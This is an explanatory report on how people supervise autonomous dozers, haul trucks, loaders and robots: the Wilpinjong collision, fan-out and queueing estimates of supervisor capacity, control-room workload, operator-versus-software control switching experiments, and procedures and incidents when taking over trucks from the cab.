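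He started again at 1.30 pm and worked southwards between the highwall and the windrow until the windrow ended, next to slot 16. The supervisor was at the console watching one of the southern dozers when the other stopped pushing, and switched to that one to find the fault. Meanwhile, DZ2003 finished a push and began to reverse. The excavator, facing away from it, moved into the slot.

DZ2003 hit the excavator at about 1.40 pm and shoved it roughly 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall. It then hit the excavator several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed coordinates. Its tracks then lost traction, and five seconds later its control system registered a fault and stopped it, about 14 seconds after first contact.

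The excavator operator tried to call the control centre, but other radio traffic blocked the call. By the time he had changed channels and reached the supervisor, the dozer had stopped. He was unhurt, but the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder, and he could not climb down safely until someone had switched the dozer to manual operation and driven it away.

### What better supervision could have prevented

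The conversation after the meal break was probably the best chance to prevent the collision. The trainee and the trainer had all three dozers on their screens, and mentioning slot 16 would have corrected the excavator operator's mistake before he started work.

The mine had aerial cameras covering the whole area, and its procedures required the people at the console to use them. On that day, nobody had reset the cameras, and their picture shared a screen with another system. A working overview could also have shown the excavator approaching an active slot.

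Field supervision also failed, because inspections missed the gap in the windrow. More inspections might have helped, but the investigators considered the windrow an unreliable barrier anyway because the dozers moved so often. A windrow that passed inspection in the morning could have a gap by lunchtime. There had been at least five remote-control movements since 6.30 am that day, an unusually high number.

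It is less clear that the supervisor should have been watching DZ2003. The side panel showed two views from it, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who reproduce the screen from just before the collision, call the oversight "entirely understandable" in someone who was finding a fault on another dozer. Watching DZ2003 would have meant ignoring the machine that had stopped. The regulator also does not say how long the excavator was in the slot before the dozer hit it, so it is hard to know whether an alert supervisor would have had time to act.

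The supervisor could not control some of the causes. Paying closer attention at the console would not have put the excavator on the map or made DZ2003 brake for it. The mine had considered collision avoidance equipment for crewed machines in the area but decided it was not reasonably practicable. Its risk assessment for running several dozers also did not consider whether more dozers, moving more often, needed more safeguards.

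The mine later fitted tracking to the excavator, gave workers portable stop devices and installed a separate screen for the aerial cameras. Crewed machines must now stay at least two slots away from an active one. The mine also set up a point on the access ramp where anyone bringing a machine in or out has to talk to the supervisor. None of the changes the regulator lists reduces the number of dozers per supervisor.

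### The formula for machines per person

The usual way to estimate how many machines one person can serve comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the *fan-out*. It depends on *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* (IT), which is how long a person needs to get it working well again:

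fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each dozer works for 15 minutes before it needs five minutes of help. The fan-out is 15/5 + 1 = 4. The supervisor helps dozer A for five minutes, then B, C and D. By then, 20 minutes have passed and A needs help again. The "+ 1" is the machine the supervisor is helping while the other three work.

The 12-pass rule sets an upper limit on neglect time. If each pass took four minutes, a dozer could run for at most 48 minutes without contact, and the formula would allow ten dozers per person. In practice, supervisors have at most four, partly because faults interrupt missions long before the twelfth pass.

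The formula describes an ideal timetable in which the supervisor never rests and each dozer needs help exactly when the supervisor has finished helping the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

The fixed timing is also unrealistic. The table below keeps the averages of 15 and five minutes but lets both times vary at random. It uses a standard queueing model in which dozers wait their turn for one supervisor.

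| Dozers | Supervisor busy | Dozers working, on average | Average wait for help (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 79% | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 89% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 95% | 2.8 | 11.7 |

In the ideal timetable, three of the four dozers are working at any moment and none waits for help. With random timing, an average of only 2.4 are working, and a dozer that needs help waits about as long as the help takes. When a dozer stops, the supervisor is already busy about two times in three.

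*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, the largest team one person could manage was always at least as big as the fan-out. The difference may depend on what counts as managing. In the table, a fifth dozer still adds some output, so a mine owner who cares only about tonnes might want it, even though each stopped dozer then waits eight minutes.

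Olsen and Goodrich point out another weakness in their formula. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, which raises the fan-out even though the robot gets less done. They also warn that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

### Waiting for help, and needing it unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

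fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With the 5.2-minute wait from the table, the estimate for the dozers falls from 4 to about 2.5. Waiting time includes time in the queue while the supervisor is busy with another machine, and time when a machine needs attention but the supervisor has not noticed.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. After selecting a drone in trouble, participants took an average of 82 seconds to give it a solution. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When a participant failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds.

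Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, and the authors advise against generalising from so few, so the exact percentages mean little for a mine.

The more useful finding is that unnoticed problems wasted much more time than queues did, and Wilpinjong shows why this matters. The southern dozer stopped, and the supervisor went to help it. DZ2003 was much more likely to hurt someone, but it kept moving normally and never joined the queue, because a machine can alert the supervisor only to problems that its automation is designed to detect.

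### When several machines stop at once

The queueing table assumes that each dozer stops independently, but the same radio failure or heavy rain can affect several machines at once. Suppose all four dozers stop at the same moment and each needs five minutes of help. The first gets attention immediately, the others wait five, ten and 15 minutes, and the last starts working again after 20 minutes. The fan-out is still four, because one such episode hardly changes the averages for the shift.

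*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimates from single-robot tests that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It likewise cautions that these averages give no upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. The taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the requests created a backlog. Some taxis waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

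Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued that it showed remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo's staff were answering questions, which should take less time than driving a machine out of trouble, so a dozer supervisor with the same burst of requests would probably fall behind sooner.

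One way to shorten the queue is to let each robot decide whether its problem is worth interrupting the operator, as *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) does. Small bursts of requests may also be manageable, since *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that alert, rested remote operators could handle more than one request at a time, within limits.

At the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, where underground loaders drive themselves between stints of manual loading, the crews worked out their own arrangements. One person could control four loaders but found it too tiring, and three worked best. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that some crews gave each operator three loaders, while others let any of the three operators on shift take any loader. Sharing the loaders should shorten the wait when one operator is busy and another is free, but it helps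 much less when a network failure stops every loader.

### Inside the truck control rooms

Controllers of autonomous truck fleets supervise many more machines than a dozer supervisor does. A controller interviewed for Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), gave an average of about 25 trucks per controller, and compared this with a staffed mine, where 40 truck drivers can think for themselves. The average is one person's account, not an industry standard.

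By the formula, if a controller in this case spent one minute on a truck each time, every truck would have to run for 24 minutes without needing anything. Even then, the controller would have no time for anyone else.

Controllers have other work. For *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), Pascoe and colleagues interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine. The jobs left for people after automation included building the virtual model of the mine, clearing objects that the trucks had detected and calling trucks in to be loaded.

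The most detailed account is by Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*. Over six years, she observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies, some running staffed fleets and some autonomous ones. She also interviewed more than 100 people informally and worked as a controller for five months.

She listed 232 tasks involved in running a mining fleet. The controller had some part in 122 of them and was directly responsible for 52, while no other role was responsible for more than 17. Some of the extra work, such as monitoring the weather and creek levels, had little to do with trucks. Controllers also had to write shift reports by hand, although the fleet system already recorded much of the data.

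These tasks often overlapped. Controllers took several radio calls an hour, answered phone calls and emails, and responded to alarms while they monitored the fleet. They had to act on something every few minutes. If these other demands took up half of a controller's time, the formula would give about 12 trucks instead of 25.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that people in the pit cannot tell whether a controller is already on another call, and may not realise how long their last request will take. At Wilpinjong, the excavator operator could not reach the supervisor in the seconds when he most needed to, because the radio channel was busy.

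Chirgwin commonly saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and sometimes for the whole 12-hour shift. Several fell asleep at their desks. Often no trained replacement was available, so when a controller took a break, a colleague or supervisor had to take on that person's trucks as well as their own work, which could double their workload.

Of 50 controllers Chirgwin interviewed, 38 reported health problems such as migraines and poor sleep. The study cannot show that the work caused these problems, because it had no comparison group and shift work alone could explain some of them. Chirgwin also had long experience in the industry, including with a manufacturer, and acknowledges the risk of bias. She did not count how often controllers missed breaks. But controllers at all the companies she studied made similar complaints, and those who had worked with both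 kinds of fleet said automation had increased their workload.

### Staffing since then

The main change in staffing came during Chirgwin's study, when mines with growing autonomous fleets introduced a *builder*, who maintains the mine model and takes some of the radio calls. The controller Pascoe interviewed worked with a builder. Builders also struggle with interruptions, because requests to enter the site break into work that needs long concentration.

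Some companies also moved controllers to city offices, where breaks improved. But the crews there still seemed understaffed, and many controllers had to drive more than half an hour home after a 12-hour shift. Nationally recognised training for control room operators appeared only towards the end of the study.

In 2024, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues still described a vicious cycle in which a shortage of controllers leaves the rest overworked, so more of them leave. Mines then find it hard to release the remaining staff for training. Suppliers such as CiDi are promoting much larger fleets for each person to supervise.

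A more recent but much smaller study looked at the underground mine whose loader operators lost their Wi-Fi. For *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, presented at the World Mining Congress in June 2026, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas interviewed ten people there, including five control room operators, and watched the work for three days.

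Some operators ran one loader and others ran up to three. One found the workload similar to manual driving, while another found it higher because it was hard to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. Shift handovers were short and varied by operator. The system had no audible alarms, so an operator had to be looking at the right screen to notice a problem.

Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. At Northparkes, operators had to acknowledge frequent fault messages that were irrelevant to their work, and at least one then failed to react to a critical error. The mine reduced the number of alarms.

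### One person and several construction machines

Construction companies are selling similar arrangements, but most of the public information comes from the companies themselves. An undated Construction Briefing article on autonomous jobsites quotes several of them. One, Teleo, fits existing machines with a system it calls Supervised Autonomy, which keeps human operators involved. Its chief executive said the system lets operators "do a lot more than previously". Teleo was testing it on North American sites when the article was written.

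Built Robotics described a new job, the robotics equipment operator, for people who take a 30-hour course and then run and manage its machines. It worked with the International Union of Operating Engineers to offer a certificate.

These statements describe what the products are for, but provide no evidence of how well one person can manage several machines. The article gives no figures for how often the machines needed help or how long they waited for it, and cites no independent tests. A short course may be enough to learn the controls, but the supervisors at Lake Vermont needed extensive training to operate up to four dozers doing a repetitive job.

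Building sites probably also have shorter neglect times than mines. Olsen and Goodrich explain that a robot's neglect time depends on how complex its surroundings are, particularly how densely obstacles are packed. A construction excavator may have to deal with buried pipes, changing plans and people on foot, and each new trench may need fresh instructions. If it worked alone for six minutes and then needed four minutes of help, the formula would give a fan-out of 2.5, before allowing for waiting.

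A contractor could measure much of this on a trial site by logging when each machine stopped, when the operator responded and how long the help took. The log would not show how often a machine kept working while someone was in its path. At Wilpinjong, DZ2003 registered a fault only after its tracks had been slipping for five seconds.

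## Switches started by the operator, the machine or either

The supervisor at Wilpinjong could override any dozer, but the dozers' automation could not take over from a person who was driving badly. Some remotely operated robots have software that can do this, and researchers have tested what happens when the operator and the software can each take control from the other.

### Three arrangements

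In *operator-initiated* switching, only the person may change the machine's mode. In *machine-initiated* switching, only the control software may. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either may.

| Arrangement | What triggers a switch | Who can refuse | What happens in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-initiated | The person's judgement | Nobody, unless the design includes a check such as fleet control's approval | The person's choice stands, and a machine in trouble waits until someone notices |
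| Machine-initiated | A fault, a set limit or a measured drop in performance | Nobody, though the person may still have an emergency stop | The software's choice stands, even if the person it hands over to is not ready |
| Mixed-initiative | Any of these | Neither side outright, but each can switch back | The latest switch stands until the other side reverses it, unless the design ranks them |

A machine can start a switch either by giving up control or by taking it from a person. When a dozer stops after 12 passes and gives up control, the transfer is fairly safe because the dozer is standing still, but it adds to the supervisor's queue. Software that takes control from a person must correctly detect that the person is performing worse than it would. Systems that brake a truck against its driver's input take control briefly and for one purpose.

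One person can start a switch and another can take over. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which two people supervise 12 laboratory robots. One walks among the robots with a portable keyboard and can put any of them into standby, and the other takes over remotely through a virtual-reality headset. A program trained on the first person's past decisions can also trigger a takeover. The robot discards its queued movements and waits until the remote operator's control signal is live. A mine's field crew could work with a control room in much the same way, since the crew often sees trouble before the remote operators do.

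### When the software and the driver both want control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, compared the three arrangements on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.4 m/s. In one mode a person drove it with a joypad, and in the other it drove itself to a point the person had clicked on a map.

The switching software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on a map without unexpected obstacles. The difference, e, varies from moment to moment, so the software smoothed it:

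E(now) = 0.06 × e(now) + 0.94 × E(previous)

In the first version, the software changed the mode whenever E, the smoothed error, passed 0.07 m/s. A robot standing still gives the largest possible error, 0.1 m/s, and it would take 20 such readings in a row to raise E from zero past the threshold. The software still switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting itself out of a corner.

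In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot across an arena and back. In one stretch the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made the automation worse. In another they distracted the driver with puzzles about rotated shapes. The average run took 418.5 seconds with operator-initiated switching, 392.3 with machine-initiated switching and 374.2 with mixed initiative.

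Practice probably explains much of mixed initiative's advantage in these times, because the participants had done the operator-initiated runs seven months before they tried the other two kinds. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and for four people it started none. Drivers may have worked faster because they knew the software would step in if they neglected the robot, but so few switches seem unlikely to account for a gain of 44 seconds.

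The second experiment used a real robot in an office building. Twelve people searched rooms for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims, and this time the researchers varied the order of the runs. Average times were 366.3 seconds with the joypad alone, 327.9 with operator-initiated switching and 349.5 with mixed initiative. Operator-initiated switching was significantly faster than the joypad alone, but its difference from mixed initiative was not statistically significant.

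There were significantly more switches per run when both the operator and the software could switch (15.08) than when only the operator could (9.08). Some operators left the planned route to get a better view of a hazard sign. The software detected a lack of progress and switched the robot to autonomous mode, and the operator switched it back. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. It occurred even though the software had to wait a couple of seconds between its own switches.

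The software was still working towards a goal that the driver had dropped without entering a new one, although nothing had malfunctioned. Such software would be unable to distinguish a dozer supervisor who pauses to look at a soft edge from one who has fallen asleep.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. This might mean that the conflict slowed people down, or that the software stepped in more for people who were already struggling. In mixed-initiative runs, the mode changed about every 23 seconds. Each change can lead to a *mode error*, in which a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode. The system announced the software's switches with an aircraft engine-failure alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, which would be hard to tolerate every 23 seconds in a control room.

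### Experience and the timing of interventions

Operator-initiated switching avoids this conflict but depends on people knowing when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, with 27 people from Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. The automation still steered, so intervening was closer to assigning a task than to driving.

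Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced users, who often waited to see whether the robot could free itself. After the novices intervened, the robot did not explore significantly more than it did when left alone, while the other two groups improved on the robot's own performance overall. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed the robot into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble. In another, the robot did better without human help.

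Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediate users at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question. If the pattern holds in control rooms, a trainee's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are ready to work alone.

These results are tentative because the study included only five experienced users. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

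Waiting did little harm in these tunnels, because a stuck robot only lost time. When someone may be behind a dozer, a nervous beginner who stops it at once does better than an expert who waits to see what happens. The study supports patience in redirecting a machine that is having trouble, but it provides little evidence about when to stop one.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice a problem themselves. Such requests would shorten the long, unnoticed delays that Cummings and Mitchell measured with drones, but would not have prevented the collision at Wilpinjong.

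### How the length of a takeover changes the count

Developers often report how many takeovers their system needs, but the number depends on how long they assume each one lasts. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) show this in *AURA* with a system for driving delivery robots on pavements. They ran it on 29 recorded scenes with deliberately inaccurate target points, and had software judge five times a second whether a person would need to take over. The table below converts their results for full takeovers to a rate per minute.

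| Assumed length of a takeover | Takeovers per minute | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds ("instantaneous") | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 seconds | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 seconds | 5.9 | 28.0% |

The automation and the scenes are the same in every row. Longer takeovers reduce the number of takeovers needed because a person who is already driving deals with the next few problems. The system in the bottom row has a third as many takeovers as the one in the top row but needs a person for more than four times as long, so the number of takeovers alone is a misleading measure of how good a system is.

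The assumed length of a takeover can reverse a comparison. In the same system, a person can help by drawing a path on the video instead of taking over completely. If takeovers are instantaneous, drawing reduces their number from 17.9 to 13.6 a minute. If they last three seconds, drawing raises it from 5.9 to 8.5, even though it cuts the time under human control from 28.0% to 9.7%. The paper's summary reports that takeovers become more than 44% less frequent, but that figure is based on the number of control steps a person handles. The detailed results for two-second takeovers show an increase in the number of separate takeovers.

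No person took over in this test. Ma and colleagues also ran a pilot on real pavements, where people had control for 1.73% of the time and made about 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres. At 0.5 m/s, each intervention would have lasted about a fifth of a second, and less at higher speeds. The two figures cannot both describe ordinary takeovers by a person, so they may measure different things.

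A person at a console cannot take over a machine instantly. They must first notice the alert, select the machine, wait for its video, and work out what is around it and what its automation was doing. Even the three-second row understates the time required, because it covers only the time a person holds control and leaves out the time needed to get ready.

The following table gives the distance a machine covers during that preparation if nothing slows it down. The dozer and truck speeds are only examples.

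| Time before the person acts | Small robot at 0.4 m/s | Dozer at 7 km/h | Haul truck at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 2 m |
| 3 seconds | 1.2 m | 6 m | 33 m |
| 10 seconds | 4 m | 19 m | 111 m |

Braking at a steady 2 m/s², the truck would then travel another 31 metres. A heavy machine that needs help therefore has to stop, or at least reach a safe state, before it hands over control. The robots in Zhai and colleagues' set-up wait in standby for this reason.

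### Delays, displays and catching up

The person taking over needs *situation awareness*, an up-to-date grasp of what the machines and people around a task are doing and will do next. Someone in the cab gets some of this by looking out of the window. A remote operator has to rebuild it from cameras and instruments, over a link that delays both the video and the operator's commands. With a delay of 0.3 seconds each way, a truck at 40 km/h travels almost seven metres further before the operator's response takes effect. The delay also makes steering harder, because the operator sees the result of each correction late and may already have added another.

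Chiou and colleagues had this problem in one office, where weak Wi-Fi delayed the commands, the video and the robot's position on the map. The delay affected every run, so the experiment cannot show how much time it added. The display also contributed to the conflict over control. The drivers had a forward camera and a map, and some left the planned route because they could not read a sign clearly. With a better camera, they might have stayed on the route and triggered fewer interventions by the software.

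A control system could also help by warning the operator earlier. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that would predict situations the automation cannot handle by planning ahead, then either avoid them or request a handover in advance and explain why. The paper outlines a car simulator study comparing a plain beep with an earlier request, a later explanation, or both.

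Advance warning would suit some mining transfers better than others. A dozer's control system can count passes, so it could warn the supervisor several minutes before the twelfth, but it cannot give much notice before the tracks slip. An explanation such as "lost traction while reversing in slot 16" would still save the supervisor from working out what had happened from four camera views.

### Sharing control in layers

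Some researchers want to avoid abrupt switches. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer scheme that treats direct human control and full autonomy as two ends of a continuous range. At the top layer, the person sets the goal and judges the risks. At the middle layer, the person makes the coarse movements and the robot refines them using cameras and force sensors. At the bottom layer, the robot makes fast adjustments, such as changing how hard it presses a drill.

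In the middle layer, the robot follows a weighted mix of two commands:

movement = α × person's command + (1 − α) × robot's command

When α is 1, the person has full control, and when it is 0, the robot does. If α is 0.7 and the person steers left at 10 cm/s while the robot's software would keep the tool still, the tool moves left at 7 cm/s.

The designers fix α, which sets how the person and the automation share control, in advance for each stage of a task. It changes only when the robot moves to another stage, for example after it has aligned the drill. When commands conflict, the emergency stop comes first, followed by limits on force and working area, then the person's override, then the automation. When the person holds down a grip button, their command replaces the mix. While the robot is drilling, their only override is the emergency stop.

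Chen and colleagues tested the scheme with two small robot arms in a laboratory mock-up of a building façade. Ten novices made 100 attempts in total at each task in each mode that involved a person, and the automation made 100 attempts alone.

| Task | Person only | Shared | Automation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |
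| Drilling with half the view blocked | – | 77% | 56% |
| Drilling with three-quarters blocked | – | 73% | 33% |
| Drilling with other objects moving nearby | – | 74% | 42% |

Automation was best when conditions matched its programming, and sharing control was best when they did not, because the person could correct the target or try again. Sharing also nearly halved participants' reported workload for drilling. People working alone scored very low, but they were beginners who had to turn a robot arm around to reach the far side of a plate, so their scores are weak evidence of how a trained excavator operator would do.

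The experiment did not compare gradual sharing with a clean switch between the same steps, so it does not show that mixing the commands caused the improvement. A separate drilling test suggests that success depends heavily on which steps the person controls. In that test, 88% of attempts succeeded when the person chose the target and made the approach, but only 72% did when the person also did the fine alignment. A system with ordinary mode switches could also leave the fine alignment to the machine.

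### The case for one controller

The main objection to mixing commands on a heavy machine is that it may produce a movement that neither the operator nor the software commanded. For example, if the operator steers left around a boulder and the software steers right, giving the two commands equal weight sends the machine straight toward the boulder.

Mixing the operator's commands with the software's also makes it harder for the operator to learn from the machine's response. If the machine turns less than expected, the cause might be the ground, a delay on the link or the software's share of the command. After an accident, investigators would need a record of both commands and the weight given to each at every moment to establish who was steering.

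Under mixed initiative, only one side drives at a time, but either side can switch control without the other's agreement. The Gothenburg ferry's central unit guards against this by requiring confirmation before a switch.

There are good arguments for letting software take control. Operators already share control with software on excavators that keep themselves centred over a trench, and few would want to give up that help. Chiou and colleagues also note that such software provides a backup if the operator collapses or the link fails. For machines on the ground, however, stopping usually deals with both emergencies and does not require the software to guess what the operator was trying to do.

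The two positions overlap, because Chen's ranking settles in advance whose command wins and so identifies one controller whenever the two sides seriously disagree. A sensible rule for heavy machines would be to keep that ranking and give one named party control authority at any moment. Software could refine that party's commands within fixed limits, stop the machine or ask for a transfer, but it should not take over the driving from a person who is still actively in control. An operator could take over from the automation at any time, though a moving machine would have to stop first.

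### From small robots to machines of a hundred tonnes

None of these experiments used an excavator, a loader or a dozer, and their results carry over to such machines only in part.

The conflict for control should carry over, because it arises when two controllers have different goals and equal rights to switch, regardless of the machine's size. The effect of takeover length on the count is mostly arithmetic, so it should apply to a truck fleet as well. The finding that people help most when conditions differ from what the automation was programmed for is plausible on a mine, but the point at which a person becomes useful will depend on the automation and the operator's skill.

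The times and success rates are not a sound basis for designing a mine's procedures. The participants were mostly students, researchers and beginners, and they had only one robot to attend to, while a dozer supervisor may also have three other machines and a radio to monitor. The robots worked on floors and fixed plates or in simulated tunnels. On a real site, a loaded machine can slide, sink or tip, and a remote operator cannot feel this through the seat.

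The consequences of an unwanted switch differ even more. In the office building, a slow robot wandered off for a few seconds before the driver took back control, but a dozer that did the same could crush someone.

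## Taking over from the cab and returning the machine to autonomy

Unlike taking over from a console, taking over a haul truck from the cab requires the driver to walk up to it and climb a ladder. Until the driver reaches the mode switch, the automation or the control room determines whether the truck moves, so it could move while the driver is approaching or climbing. Returning the truck to autonomy carries a similar risk, because the driver gives up control before climbing down and walking away.

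### The steps of a normal takeover

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* gives an unusually detailed public account of boarding autonomous trucks. The account comes from a workshop in which eight or nine people from the industry described how crews work around these trucks on a generic mine. Manufacturers' systems differ, so a real site needs its own procedure. The table below covers the whole cycle, from boarding a truck to returning it to autonomy. Some of its checks, such as repeating a truck's number over the radio, come from ordinary good practice rather than the workshop.

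| Step | What the person must know | What can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the truck | It is stationary and will not move off by itself | Control room reports it suspended; its symbol and colour change on the crew's screen |
| Confirm its state | This is the right truck, its engine is off and its brakes are on | Truck number over the radio; mode light; extra lights on the front |
| Approach | The lock covers the ground they will walk on | Screen in the crew's vehicle, before they get out |
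| Board | Nobody will restart it while they are on the ladder | Radio agreement with the control room; front lights still show engine off |
| Select manual | The truck now takes its commands from the cab | Switch position and mode light, which should agree |
| Drive | Other vehicles have its position, and the road ahead is free | Control room sees it move on the map and confirms the road |
| Leave | It will stay where it is | Parking brake, level ground |
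| Clear the area | Everyone who came in has gone out | Head count; a radio report from each crew |
| Release | It is the right truck, with a current task and map | Control room repeats the truck number and destination |

A stationary truck with its brakes on is not necessarily safe to approach, because it may be suspended or in exception mode. The workshop's rule was that nobody boards a truck while its engine is running. In a known parking area, this means locking the area and shutting the truck down remotely. On a haul road, the crew wait for the truck to stop, lock the area and then turn off the engine remotely. Lights on the front of the truck, which staffed trucks do not have, confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on.

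The Department of Mines and Petroleum defines a "safe state" as a condition, running or shut down, in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. The term can cause confusion because a truck in exception mode could meet this definition and still be dangerous to climb. After the boarding near miss, WorkSafe WA (2025) told mines to define the safe states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to observe crews at work and compare their practice with their training. Lights alone are not enough, because crews may not look at them, as happened in the near miss.

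The lights show that the brakes are on, but not that they will hold. The workshop did not consider a truck on a slope stably parked, so a crew would assess the risk before anyone approached the truck on foot.

The lock has a similar weakness. The crew create it from their own vehicle, whose equipment must be logged in and working, and the vehicle should stay there for as long as they need protection. The vehicle's screen shows the locked area, but nothing marks its edge on the ground, so someone inspecting a tyre can walk out of it without noticing. The workshop's suggestions included a laser line, augmented-reality glasses, an audible warning and a protective bubble for each person on foot.

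A second crew may find the area already locked and decide that they do not need their own lock. They then lose their protection when the first crew finish and unlock it. The vehicle rule does not apply in places such as a designated transition area, where people carry a portable stop device and speak to the control room instead.

A person who takes over from the cab also needs manual driving skills. In February 2018, a worker inspecting and calibrating an autonomous truck in Western Australia drove it a short distance and parked it. The truck kept rolling and hit a light vehicle, but nobody was hurt. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, suggest that the worker may have lost some manual driving skill. That is plausible at a mine where people seldom drive the trucks, but a brake fault or a practised driver's moment of inattention could also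 have caused the collision.

### Fifteen seconds in manual mode

On 19 June 2014, a check driver was calibrating an autonomous truck from its cab on a Western Australian haul road. The driver apparently switched it to manual by mistake. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted a windrow. Nobody was hurt, and the mine suspended its autonomous fleet.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues class this as a mode error. The switch to manual had ended automated steering and given control authority to a person who did not know they had it. That person left the steering alone, which was right only while the truck was autonomous.

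The regulator's summary gives no speed, but in 15 seconds a truck travels 83 metres at 20 km/h and 167 metres at 40 km/h. Someone who knew they were driving would have had plenty of time to steer or brake, so the delay suggests that the driver did not notice the mode change, rather than that they reacted slowly. The summary does not say whether the cab gave a warning.

A guard over the switch would make an accidental press less likely, but it would also slow down a driver who needed to take over because the calibration was going badly. The ability to take over in that situation is one reason to have a person in the cab.

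One compromise would be to leave the switch easy to reach but have the truck sound an alarm and brake if the driver did not touch the steering or pedals within two seconds of the change. At 40 km/h, and with braking of 2 m/s², the truck would stop after 53 metres instead of travelling 167. On a wet road it would need more distance, and hard braking could make it slide.

### Driving before the truck appears on the map

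On 3 October 2018, an autonomous truck stopped on a ramp in a Western Australian open pit. The mine set up a single lane so that other autonomous trucks could get past. A worker who arrived to recover the stopped truck drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The trucks made contact and stopped on the ramp.

According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the recovered truck took some time after start-up to begin broadcasting its position. Nothing in the cab indicated the delay, and the driver could not see the other truck coming from behind. Haight and Burgess-Limerick add that the approaching truck's control system did not have the recovered truck's position, and that by the time the recovered truck entered the lane, it was too late for the other to stop.

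No part had to fail for this to happen:

1. The engine started and the truck accepted manual control, as it should.
2. Its positioning and broadcasting equipment began its normal start-up.
3. The worker drove off before that start-up had finished.
4. The passing truck continued along the lane it had permission to use.

The events happened in a dangerous order, and nothing in the system prevented this. If the start-up took 30 seconds, a truck climbing the ramp at 15 km/h would cover 125 metres in that time. It could be well down the ramp when the worker turned the key and alongside the recovered truck when that truck pulled out.

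An engineer who checks one component at a time would consider what happens if the broadcasting equipment breaks, but not what happens in its first half minute of normal operation. The engineer might find that a breakdown is safe, for example because other trucks stop when a vehicle drops off the network. An engineer using STPA is more likely to find the problem, because STPA includes checking whether a command such as "drive" can come too early. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use the collision to argue that mines need STPA, or a method that examines how people make decisions, as well as the traditional analysis of failures.

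Their account deserves some caution because the regulator's summary says only that the recovered truck's proximity detection and site awareness system was "not fully operational", which could also describe a fault. Even if every part did meet its specification, letting someone drive the truck before others can detect it is a design flaw. A traditional analysis could also find that flaw if the engineers counted the system starting late as a failure.

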